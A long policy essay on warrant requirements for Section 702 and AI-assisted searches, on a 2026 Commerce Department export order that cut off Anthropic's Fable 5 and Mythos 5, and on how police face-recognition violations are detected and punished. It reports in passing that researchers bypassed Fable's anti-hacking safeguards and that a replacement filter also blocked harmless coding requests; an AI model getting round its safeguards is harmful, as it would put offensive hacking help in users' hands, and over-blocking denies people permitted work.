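Some members of Congress want to require warrants for searching data that agencies have already collected. In March 2026 Senators Mike Lee and Ron Wyden introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would renew Section 702 until April 2030 but require a warrant to search the data collected under it for Americans' messages. The bill would also limit how long agencies keep some of the data and stop federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data from brokers, according to Biometric Update. The House passed a narrower bill against such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

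The Surveillance Accountability Act, H.R. 8470, sponsored by the Republican representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert, goes much further. It would require a warrant before the government obtained personal data held by a bank, phone company, cloud service or data broker. A customer's contract with the company would waive that protection only if the waiver was knowing, voluntary and explicit, which would address the weather app example. The bill would also define "search" to include analysing data about a person's digital or physical life, as well as acquiring it. It makes exceptions for emergencies, consent, publicly available information and things in plain view, but police could not use these exceptions to collect or analyse faces or vehicle movements without informed consent.

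Massie argues that constitutional protection should not depend on whether information sits on a phone, in the cloud or with a company. Supporters of the Lee and Wyden bill think requiring a warrant would not hinder investigators much. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that agents will usually have probable cause when an American really is involved in a threat, and that the bill has an exception for emergencies. It cites the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the government's watchdog for the programme, which found in 2023 that the agencies had not shown that searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole.

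National security officials and some lawmakers in both parties say a warrant rule would slow or weaken intelligence work while threats from China, Iran and others are growing (Defense One, 2026). Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told senators in 2023 that the rule would amount to a ban, because agents often search before they have probable cause and couldn't wait for a court when they did have it.

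Wray's argument is most convincing about victims. Suppose an agent wants to know whether foreign hackers are discussing an attack on an American hospital. The agent has no probable cause to suspect the hospital of anything, so a warrant requirement based on suspicion is the wrong test. The hospital could consent, but only if the agent were free to tell it about the threat. The argument is less convincing about suspects, because if agents often search for Americans without probable cause, the bills are meant to stop that practice.

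In 2024 the Biden White House objected that under a ban on purchases, American agencies would lose access to data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. That's true, and it is a reason to restrict the brokers as well. It doesn't show that the police should have the data, since the police, unlike an advertiser, can arrest someone after drawing the wrong conclusion from their movements.

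H.R. 8470 also has a drafting problem, because "analysis" could describe both a model that profiles a whole city and a detective sorting a suspect's bank statements by date. According to Biometric Update, the bill's definition of a search also includes investigative acts aimed at a specific person, which make up most detective work. Courts would probably have to narrow the bill to make it workable, and they might end up applying it mainly to collection.

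### Attaching a warrant to a question

A warrant can fairly easily cover a search for a named person. An agent types in a name or email address, the computer can record it, and a judge can ask whether there is good reason to look for that person. Courts have begun to treat such a search as separate from the earlier collection of the data.

In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that searching the Section 702 database raises a separate Fourth Amendment question, even if the government collected the messages lawfully. In 2025 the trial court decided that searching the database for information about an American requires a warrant. It relied on *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court said that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to search it. The surveillance court takes a different view, according to Americans for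 Responsible Innovation, so Congress would have to act to make the rule uniform.

Section 702 defines a "query" as the use of terms to retrieve communications, which fits an analyst typing a name into a search box. But an AI model can identify people without being given their names. An analyst could ask it to read everything one foreign target has received and list the people who seem to be helping the target. If an American's name first appeared in the answer, a rule about searching for Americans might not apply, although the American would be no better off than if the analyst had typed in the name.

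The law could instead require approval before officers see who the answer is about. Intelligence agencies already do something similar when they replace Americans' names in their reports with labels such as "U.S. Person 1". An official who wants the name needs approval from the agency that holds it, not from a judge. A warrant rule could give that decision to a court, at least when investigators want to use the name in a criminal case.

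There can't be probable cause against a person nobody has identified, so the judge would need something else to assess. Geofence warrants are the nearest precedent. The judge would approve the data to be analysed, the question and the period, and officers would return to justify each narrowing of the list of people, as Jackson thought they should have done in *Chatrie*. But the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are forbidden "general" warrants, so courts in some parts of the country may reject this approach.

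Much would depend on how many innocent people the query was likely to identify. In 2025 a suspect in a child exploitation case told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The Congressional Research Service recounts that federal agents then got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that prompt on about April 18. Few people are likely to have typed it. A warrant for everyone who had asked a chatbot about explosives would also identify chemistry students and novelists. A judge should refuse such a warrant unless officers could narrow it by place, date or wording.

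*Chatrie* also shows how much such a system can depend on someone outside the police holding the data. Google refused to hand over further details on all 19 users, although the warrant didn't clearly require officers to shorten the list. If the police had bought the same records from a broker, they could have tracked all 19 without asking anyone. A warrant for analysis would therefore need a substitute for Google, such as a separate office that runs the approved search and withholds names until a judge approves their release.

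Software that runs continuously is harder to fit into this procedure, because nobody asks it separate questions. An AI agent may also run thousands of searches to answer a single request. Courts couldn't keep up if every search required a warrant, but if each request required one, a single warrant might cover a whole city. Kerr's proposal to cap "customer-hours" offers a way around this. The order could limit how many people's records the software may open and what period it may examine, however many searches it runs. The software would have to stop and return to the judge when it reached either limit.

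## Whether a general-purpose model can be controlled like an export

A cap on how many people's records software may open would restrain American agencies, because they answer to American courts, but it would not restrain a foreign army using an American model. Governments use export controls for that problem, and these work best when officials can identify an item's purpose and see it leave the country. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, and people abroad can use it without receiving a copy. Officials had trouble identifying purpose well before chatbots, when they tried to control hacking tools.

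### The 2013 controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own export law. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software", largely because of discoveries made during and after the Arab uprisings of 2011. Protesters who broke into Egypt's state security offices found an offer to sell the government FinFisher, spyware made by the British-German firm Gamma. Researchers later found spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team on the computers of Moroccan journalists and an activist in the United Arab Emirates.

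To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to escape detection or defeat a device's defences. It also had to extract or alter data, or change how a program normally runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. Most "exploits", pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, do the last of these, and security researchers routinely write them to prove that a flaw is real.

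The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who took an infected laptop abroad would then have been an exporter. The technology clause worried researchers most, because someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to explain to that company how an attacker could exploit it. In 2015 HP withdrew as sponsor of a hacking contest in Japan, citing the complexity of getting licences.

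The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would by default have refused licences for tools that use flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Because of the deemed export rule, a US security firm might have needed a licence before its foreign engineers could discuss a flaw with colleagues. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and dropped the proposal. The United States went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt people who disclose flaws or respond to cyberattacks.

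Commerce issued a rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. A broad exception lets companies sell most of the controlled tools to most buyers without a licence. The exception leaves out many government buyers in countries that raise security concerns, and any buyer the exporter has reason to know will break into systems without the owner's permission. The United States took eight years to produce a control that security companies could accept, and did so by relying less on what the software was and more on who was buying it.

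Nobody publishes full figures on spyware exports, so it's hard to say how much the controls reduced them. Individual cases suggest that the controls' effect depended heavily on the government granting the licences. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence covering many countries and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked emails had exposed the company's customers. Israel isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control lists, and its defence ministry approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. In Germany, by contrast, prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, a step that didn't require it to define spyware.

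### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Soon afterwards the government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards.

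In a letter that arrived on June 12, Lutnick required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order also barred some of Anthropic's own engineers.

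Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

The administration gave a very different account. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Sacks thought the flaw could give people a working cyberweapon. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out both versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened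 its own defences. That concern would be a reason to delay any model with similar capabilities, whether or not its safeguards had failed.

On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. Anthropic could again supply Mythos to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

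Commerce withdrew the rest of the order on June 30. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, along with computing power to test them.

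Anthropic also reported that several less capable models, including some from its competitors, could match what Fable had done in the Amazon report. If so, the order took away a capability that people could still get elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the government has published no evidence against its finding.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, because anyone who has them has the working model. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable. Rozenshtein notes that controlling only the weights would have mainly affected the company's foreign employees, including some it needed to repair the safeguards. To cover customers, Commerce had to treat use of the model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both treating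 use as an export and controlling a model itself novel.

For 17 years the department had told companies nearly the opposite. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no controlled software or technology. Providers therefore did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. Under a later opinion, cloud companies did not need deemed export licences for the foreign administrators who maintain their systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that people use on a provider's server without downloading them.

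The 2014 opinion gives the government some support, since it says "there may be export of technology in this context" even though no software moves. The government can also argue that a chatbot differs from the services BIS had in mind. A customer who rented a server in 2009 got back their own data after processing, but a Fable user may get back instructions they never had.

The government would still have to show a "release". Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not enough, because the access must reveal something about it. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic itself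 has complained about it.

The deemed export rule excludes object code, which weakens that reply. Programmers can sometimes recover source code from object code, with difficulty, and Harvard Law Review asks why distillation should count as a release if the possibility of recovering source code doesn't. Distillation also takes many queries, so Anthropic could limit it by watching for suspicious accounts without cutting off everyone abroad.

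Another possible defence for Anthropic was the exemption for published software. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible, since the public could already use Fable. But calling the model published would be a stretch, because customers could not copy it or pass it on.

### Two legal grounds that did not quite fit

Lutnick relied on § 744.22, the rule about military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries, and on section 4817 of Title 50, which covers emerging technologies. Mayer Brown thinks there was some factual basis for using § 744.22, since reports of the models' hacking skills were public and a foreign intelligence service would plainly want them. But the firm knows of no precedent for applying that rule to every foreign person in the world.

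The best defence of the worldwide order is that a ban limited to the listed countries could have been easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer can use a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to appear to be in Canada, and Anthropic might not have been able to tell the officer from a real Canadian. But as the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, points out, the same officer could also pretend to be American or ask an American to pass on the answers. A nationality rule therefore doesn't achieve much until companies verify who their customers are.

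Commerce could have used a rule that fit better. The 2021 regulation that created § 744.22 also forbids Americans to knowingly support the same countries' military intelligence agencies, whether with goods or services. Using that ban would have avoided the argument about whether a chatbot's reply is an export. It would also have limited the order to users who probably worked for those agencies, which may be why Commerce didn't use it.

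Section 4817 lets the department impose temporary controls by informing a company that it needs a licence, which suits a private letter quite well. However, the section applies to technologies that officials have identified as emerging or foundational, and the statute sets out a process for identifying them. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice process, and on what authority it could have skipped it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

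### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein offers the government a theory that avoids most of these problems. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, regardless of who or what produced the information. If Fable gives a foreign user instructions for building a controlled item, those instructions could be an export, even though the model stays where it is.

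Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers AI answers that contain controlled information. It reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model gave information about at least one category of military equipment that would probably be controlled under the State Department's arms export rules. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was right. The article concludes that the AI company is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil penalties for export violations don't require fault, so a company could be liable even when a user tricked its model.

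The Wassenaar controls, for example, cover "technology" for developing intrusion software as a separate item, so a detailed explanation of how to turn a flaw into an attack might need a licence. But the 2017 exemption protects people who disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and the 2021 exception permits most other transfers to ordinary buyers. On this theory, Commerce could have restricted only certain answers to certain users, but it went much further.

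The theory may also be too broad, because if it is right, American AI companies have probably been exporting controlled technology without licences for years. To comply, a company would have to classify each answer while the model was writing it, work out whether the information was already public, and know the user's nationality and location. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden to a Russian in Russia, and export lawyers can spend hours on one such question.

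Rozenshtein writes that to justify blocking the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters let too many dangerous answers through. Engineers could test that claim, and the two sides disagreed about it. The Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

| What Commerce might control | How well the rules fit | Who loses access |
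|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Well; they are the working model | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy |
| Use of the model over the internet | Poorly; BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service | Every foreign user, and in practice everyone |
| Particular answers | Fairly well, if the information is needed for a controlled item | Users who ask for that information, if the company can identify them |

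### Tests of design and a model with no set purpose

Even if remote use were an export, Commerce would still need a way to decide which models to control. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, export lists generally cover software that is "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and technology that is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. SIPRI thinks basic machine-learning algorithms usually fail the "required" test because they have so many uses. It suggests looking at how developers chose and labelled the training data, since that work reflects what they wanted the model to do.

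Asking what an item was specially designed to do works for a narrow system. If an arms company trains a model on radar images of missiles, the data show what the model is for. The test doesn't work for Fable, which Anthropic trained for general use and then restricted to make it less helpful to hackers. A model that writes exploits can therefore fall outside the 2013 controls, even if it writes them better than any tool on the list, because nobody specially designed it for that.

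The "required" test gives unstable answers. If weaker models can give the same help with an attack, Fable isn't required for it. Mythos may be required for harder attacks, since Anthropic says it finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. But that would change once a competitor caught up, and the department would have to reconsider its decision with every major release. Mayer Brown also notes that the statute covers information "necessary" for an item, while the department's regulations use "required", and that the June letter did not identify any item.

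Controls on end uses and end users, such as § 744.22, suit a general tool better because they don't depend on its design. SIPRI cautions that officials can't control every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting trade and AI development. It prefers new list entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition systems.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features of frontier models that worry it in a temporary category of the export control list, so that every developer would know which features were controlled. The department used that category in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. Hacking ability is harder to specify than image analysis, but a published test would at least apply to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

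### Remote access in Congress and in Beijing

The House of Representatives had already concluded that export law did not cover remote use. On January 12, 2026, it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let BIS require licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled items, including through cloud services. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (quoted by his office in *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and its supporters were still campaigning for it on June 25 (FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

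The vote is awkward for the government, because most of the House voted to grant the power five months before the Anthropic letter, which depended on the department already having it. But the vote isn't decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a court interpreting a 2018 statute would give little weight to what one chamber thought in 2026. The bill was also aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres.

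Commerce has since found a way to restrict those companies without the bill. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes the department's November 2026 rule as limiting China's remote access to advanced computing, but the rule still ties the licence to a physical shipment of chips. The department can't do the same for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because nothing is shipped. Passing the bill would fix that problem, but officials would still have to decide which models to control.

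On October 16, 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. Developers would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

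Under the Chinese draft, Anthropic would have needed a licence to install Fable on a server in Brazil, but not to answer a Brazilian's question from a server in the United States. Companies can easily tell when they need a licence under such a rule, and they don't have to check anybody's nationality. But a foreign intelligence service could still use the model for hacking, so the rule would not have addressed the danger Lutnick described. China may have chosen this rule for commercial reasons, since its AI companies are trying to win customers abroad.

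### Speed, proportion and review

Commerce's June order cut off two models worldwide within hours. One letter was enough because Anthropic controlled every authorised copy of its models. The spyware controls took eight years to reach a usable form in the United States, and they depended on dozens of governments because companies in many countries can write spyware.

That advantage lasts only while other suppliers can't offer something similar. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone can download, and Japan's Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats these launches as responses to the American order. Z.ai could not have built its model in a day, so the order probably changed its marketing more than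 its plans. Still, a foreign hospital or bank choosing an AI supplier now has a reason to worry that an American one could suddenly become unavailable.

The order was much broader than the danger required. Commerce suspected a flaw in the safeguards on one kind of request, but it also cut off people using Fable for translation and homework. The graduated remedies Rasser has since proposed would have started with a patch and closer monitoring. The ban on foreign staff was also hard to justify, although Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate its reach when they say it locked out most engineers at American laboratories. The figure they cite, a foreign-born share of up to 70% among technical staff, includes many citizens and permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

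The June 26 exemption was better designed. It named the organisations that could use Mythos, which is how export licences normally work, and it let them use the version with fewer safeguards because officials trusted them. An approved list suits a powerful tool with a few hundred professional users, but it would be unworkable for Fable, which is meant for the general public.

The department never explained how it had reached either decision. The four House members asked it to say by June 26 whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. Other developers needed the same information to avoid similar orders. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the government had reviewed Fable before its launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of another company's complaint.

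A court might have settled the legal questions. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The statute allowed it few other arguments.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and by the end of July its lawyers had described the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge had ruled on whether a chatbot's reply is an export. The *Bernstein* case over encryption ended in much the same way. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful, and Commerce can send another letter on the same theory.

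## Whether violations can be found and punished

The customer that sued over the June export order knew what the government had done because Fable stopped working, but a person whose face police run through a database usually notices nothing. A rule requiring officers to get approval therefore works only if somebody finds out when they skip it and can do something about it. The old surveillance laws offer four ways to detect or punish violations: courts exclude evidence, victims sue, agencies publish reports and prosecutors bring charges.

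### Evidence that never reaches a courtroom

Suppression works best when the unlawful surveillance produced the evidence prosecutors need, as a wiretap usually does. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court excluded recordings in a drug case because the Attorney General's executive assistant had approved the wiretap application, and Congress had reserved that approval for more senior officials. Such a strict rule gives the government a strong reason to follow the required procedure.

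The Wiretap Act's rule against using illegally intercepted communications as evidence doesn't cover email or texts, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether prosecutors can use recordings that officers made in good-faith reliance on a defective order. In *United States v. Rice* (2007), the court in Cincinnati ruled that they can't, because Congress hadn't written a good-faith exception into the Act. The courts in St Louis and Atlanta have allowed one. When officers violate the Constitution, federal courts generally accept the good-faith argument, and they will probably accept it in Chatrie's case. New AI tools would make this problem worse, because judges are most likely to make mistakes in the first warrants for a new tool.

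Face recognition poses a more basic problem, because prosecutors seldom offer the match as evidence. Police use the match to get a name and show that person's photo to a witness, who then testifies. Under the New York Police Department's policy of February 2026, a match does not by itself establish probable cause. This rule protects people from arrest on a match alone, but it also makes the match easier to leave out of the case.

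Tybear Miles, charged with a 2021 murder in Jersey City, asked how police had found him. An informant had recognised a man in street video, whom he knew by a nickname, and supplied an Instagram username. An officer then ran the profile photo through face recognition. The defence received two lists of possible matches, one of which ranked Miles eighth out of ten. The state police had no record of any request. New Jersey prosecutors argued that the software was only an "investigatory tool" that they wouldn't use at trial.

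On June 24, 2026, in *State v. Tybear Miles*, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ordered prosecutors to identify the software and explain how officers had used it. Fasciale (2026) reasoned that Miles could use the information to challenge the witnesses and the investigation, or to argue that one of the other candidates was guilty. Miles would have to show a particular need to get trade secrets such as the source code. The court expects defendants to receive the basic information in most cases.

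Such an order can only make prosecutors disclose information they can get. Another New Jersey defendant, Francisco Arteaga, had won broader disclosure in 2023, but prosecutors said they couldn't provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). Arteaga had by then spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

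Disclosure rules ended a criminal case in New York. Police couldn't identify a protester accused of throwing an object at a counter-protester at Columbia University, so a fire marshal searched for the face with Clearview AI, a tool that police policy did not approve. The marshal found a match in driver's licence records and emailed the detective about it. The judge wrote that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not", according to the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. In June 2025 the judge dismissed the charges, mainly because prosecutors had not pursued and disclosed the records in time (internetcases, *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*). The defendant won under New York's disclosure and speedy trial rules, not by having evidence suppressed, and might have lost in a state with weaker rules.

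Neither remedy does much for someone police wrongly arrest and then release. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face recognition search, although the man they wanted was about eight inches shorter than he was. Williams spent two days in custody. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* says Legal Aid has seen seven such wrongful arrests in five years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the national total as "at least eight", which is almost certainly too low if one legal aid office has seen seven.

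### Suing a company and suing the government

Private lawsuits are the most used of the four remedies, at least against companies. Plaintiffs have filed thousands under California's 1967 act, partly because anyone can inspect a website's code and the act provides fixed damages.

People who want to sue the federal government over secret surveillance often can't prove that they were surveilled. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to target. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by 5 votes to 4 because they could not show that anyone was about to intercept their own conversations.

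An Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, had better evidence, because officials had accidentally sent it a classified document. A trial judge eventually awarded two of its lawyers $20,400 each. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit reversed the award, holding that Congress had not waived the government's immunity from damages under the relevant part of FISA.

Local police are easier to sue, but qualified immunity protects officers unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Few such cases will exist for a new AI tool. A city has no qualified immunity, but the plaintiff must show that its policies or customs caused the harm.

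Robert Williams won a settlement from Detroit in June 2024. The city paid $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people on a face match alone or go straight from a match to a photo line-up. In 2025 Detroit police used face recognition nine times, 91% less than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The settlement is the clearest case of any of these remedies changing what police do. But it came only after three misidentifications, and Williams learned of the search only because a detective let slip during questioning that the computer must have got it wrong.

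### Reports that arrived late or not at all

The U.S. Code's *Reports concerning pen registers and trap and trace devices* requires the attorney general to tell Congress each year how many pen register orders Justice Department agencies applied for. Homeland Security agencies and state police don't have to report. Samarth (2012), in *ACLU Sues As DOJ Ignores Surveillance Transparency Law*, found that the Justice Department sent no figures for 1999 to 2003 until 2004, when it delivered them all at once. It then did the same with roughly the next four years.

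During the second gap, from 2004 to 2008, the department's use of pen registers rose from 10,885 to 21,152, according to the ACLU's *Congress Left in Dark on DOJ Wiretaps*. Congress hadn't been checking for the reports. A Senate staffer discovered they were missing only when asked to compile them, according to the Benton Institute's *Congress Left in Dark on DOJ Wiretaps*.

The annual Wiretap Report has been far more dependable than the pen register report, probably because judges and prosecutors report separately. If a prosecutor doesn't report a wiretap, the judge's report reveals the omission. The pen register report depends on one department describing its own conduct. That arrangement can still work when someone expects the report. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its FISA pen register report for the second half of 2024 with the committees that oversee intelligence on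 June 30, 2025.

Reports on face recognition have the same weakness as the pen register report. The early Massachusetts figures counted only requests police sent through official channels. New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. In 2022 the city's police inspector found that the face recognition policy largely complied with the act but gave "minimal information" about how police used the technology, according to Biometric Update.

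### Officers rarely face charges

Unlawful interception is punishable by up to five years in prison, for officials as well as private citizens. Tara Lenich, a Brooklyn prosecutor, forged judges' signatures on wiretap orders for more than a year to eavesdrop on a detective and a colleague. She pleaded guilty in 2017 and went to prison on a sentence of about a year. Phone companies had accepted the forged orders, so even a system that requires a court order and an outside company's cooperation can fail if nobody checks the orders against the court's records.

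Intelligence staff who misuse surveillance systems have generally faced discipline rather than prosecution. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley about twelve cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, some to spy on partners. He mentioned referrals to the Justice Department but no convictions. Under New York's face recognition policy, misuse can lead to "administrative or criminal penalties" (Amsterdam News, 2025), but prosecutors depend on police for most of their cases, so they have little reason to charge an officer over a database search.

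### How police broke face recognition rules

New Orleans has the best-documented breach. A 2022 ordinance limited face recognition to investigations of particular violent crimes and banned its use as a "surveillance tool". Yet from 2023 Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, sent alerts to officers' phones whenever its cameras detected someone on its watchlist. Police paused the alerts in April 2025 amid questions from the *Washington Post*, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). Common Dreams reported that Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick wanted to be "sure" the alerts complied with the law before they resumed.

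The city opened an inquiry into how many officers had used the alerts, how many people they had arrested and how often the matches were wrong, according to eWeek. Project NOLA said it had played a part in 34 arrests. Lagarde said he had been open about the system from the start. The ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that an outside organisation's use of live face recognition broke the ordinance.

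*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025, despite the pause. Matthew Wollenweber, the researcher who obtained the emails, filed a complaint. The department dismissed it, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search was not a "use" of face recognition. Wollenweber also found no order telling officers to stop. The city council considered an ordinance that would have made the system legal, but did not pass it (Agaro, 2025). Stanley thinks the practice probably continues, but the emails end in November because the department stopped supplying records.

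Police elsewhere have exploited the same gap. San Francisco banned police use of face recognition in 2019, but officers asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, none of them successful, and police in Austin made 13 such requests despite a ban, according to a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation summarised by Biometric Update. San Francisco's former district attorney Chesa Boudin told reporters that officers can also circulate a "be on the lookout" flyer and let another department decide to run the photo, which lets them deny having asked (FindBiometrics). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, had access to face recognition but treated its list of candidates as probable cause and arrested innocent people as a result, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

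| Breach | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans: live alerts from 2023 | Reporters, then a researcher's records requests | Official pause; complaint against officers dismissed |
| San Francisco: outside searches despite the 2019 ban | Reporters | Prosecutors became warier of cases that might involve a hidden match |
| New York: fire marshal's Clearview search | Emails disclosed to the defence | Charges dismissed; Legal Aid sued for the fire department's records |
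| New York: about 8,700 searches without a supervisor's review | City inspector, November 2026 | Police said they were reviewing the report |

Only the last of these came to light through an official check. The inspector again found that police largely complied with the POST Act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The figure of 8,700 missed reviews, in a year when police ran about 26,000 searches, comes from press coverage summarised in CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software. An inspector with access to the records could count the missed reviews, which no defendant or reporter could have done.

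### Reporting without searching

Some proposals would require AI companies to report dangerous uses of their models, which would alert the government to violations that no officer could see. The closest precedent is Section 2258A of the federal criminal code. It requires online services that find sexual images of children to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it doesn't require them to look for such images.

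The law has stayed constitutional because it requires companies to report but not to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a company that scans its own service doesn't need a warrant. If Congress ordered it to scan, a court could treat the company as the government's agent and each scan as a warrantless search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the law because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out the drawback that a company can avoid reports by not looking. In 2023, Meta's services made more than 30 million reports and Apple made 267, by the national centre's count.

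An AI company could do the same by offering models that run on customers' own devices, or by encrypting chats so that its staff can't read them. De Mello Barreto suggests a middle course based on the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks keep records of transactions that the government can then obtain through legal process. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974. But chats are much more intimate than bank records, and a court that followed *Carpenter* might not accept a requirement that companies keep all of them. De Mello Barreto proposes automatic scanning only for signs of catastrophic misuse, such as work on biological weapons. A law requiring that scanning would face a problem that Section 2258A avoided by making companies report what they find but not requiring them to search for it.

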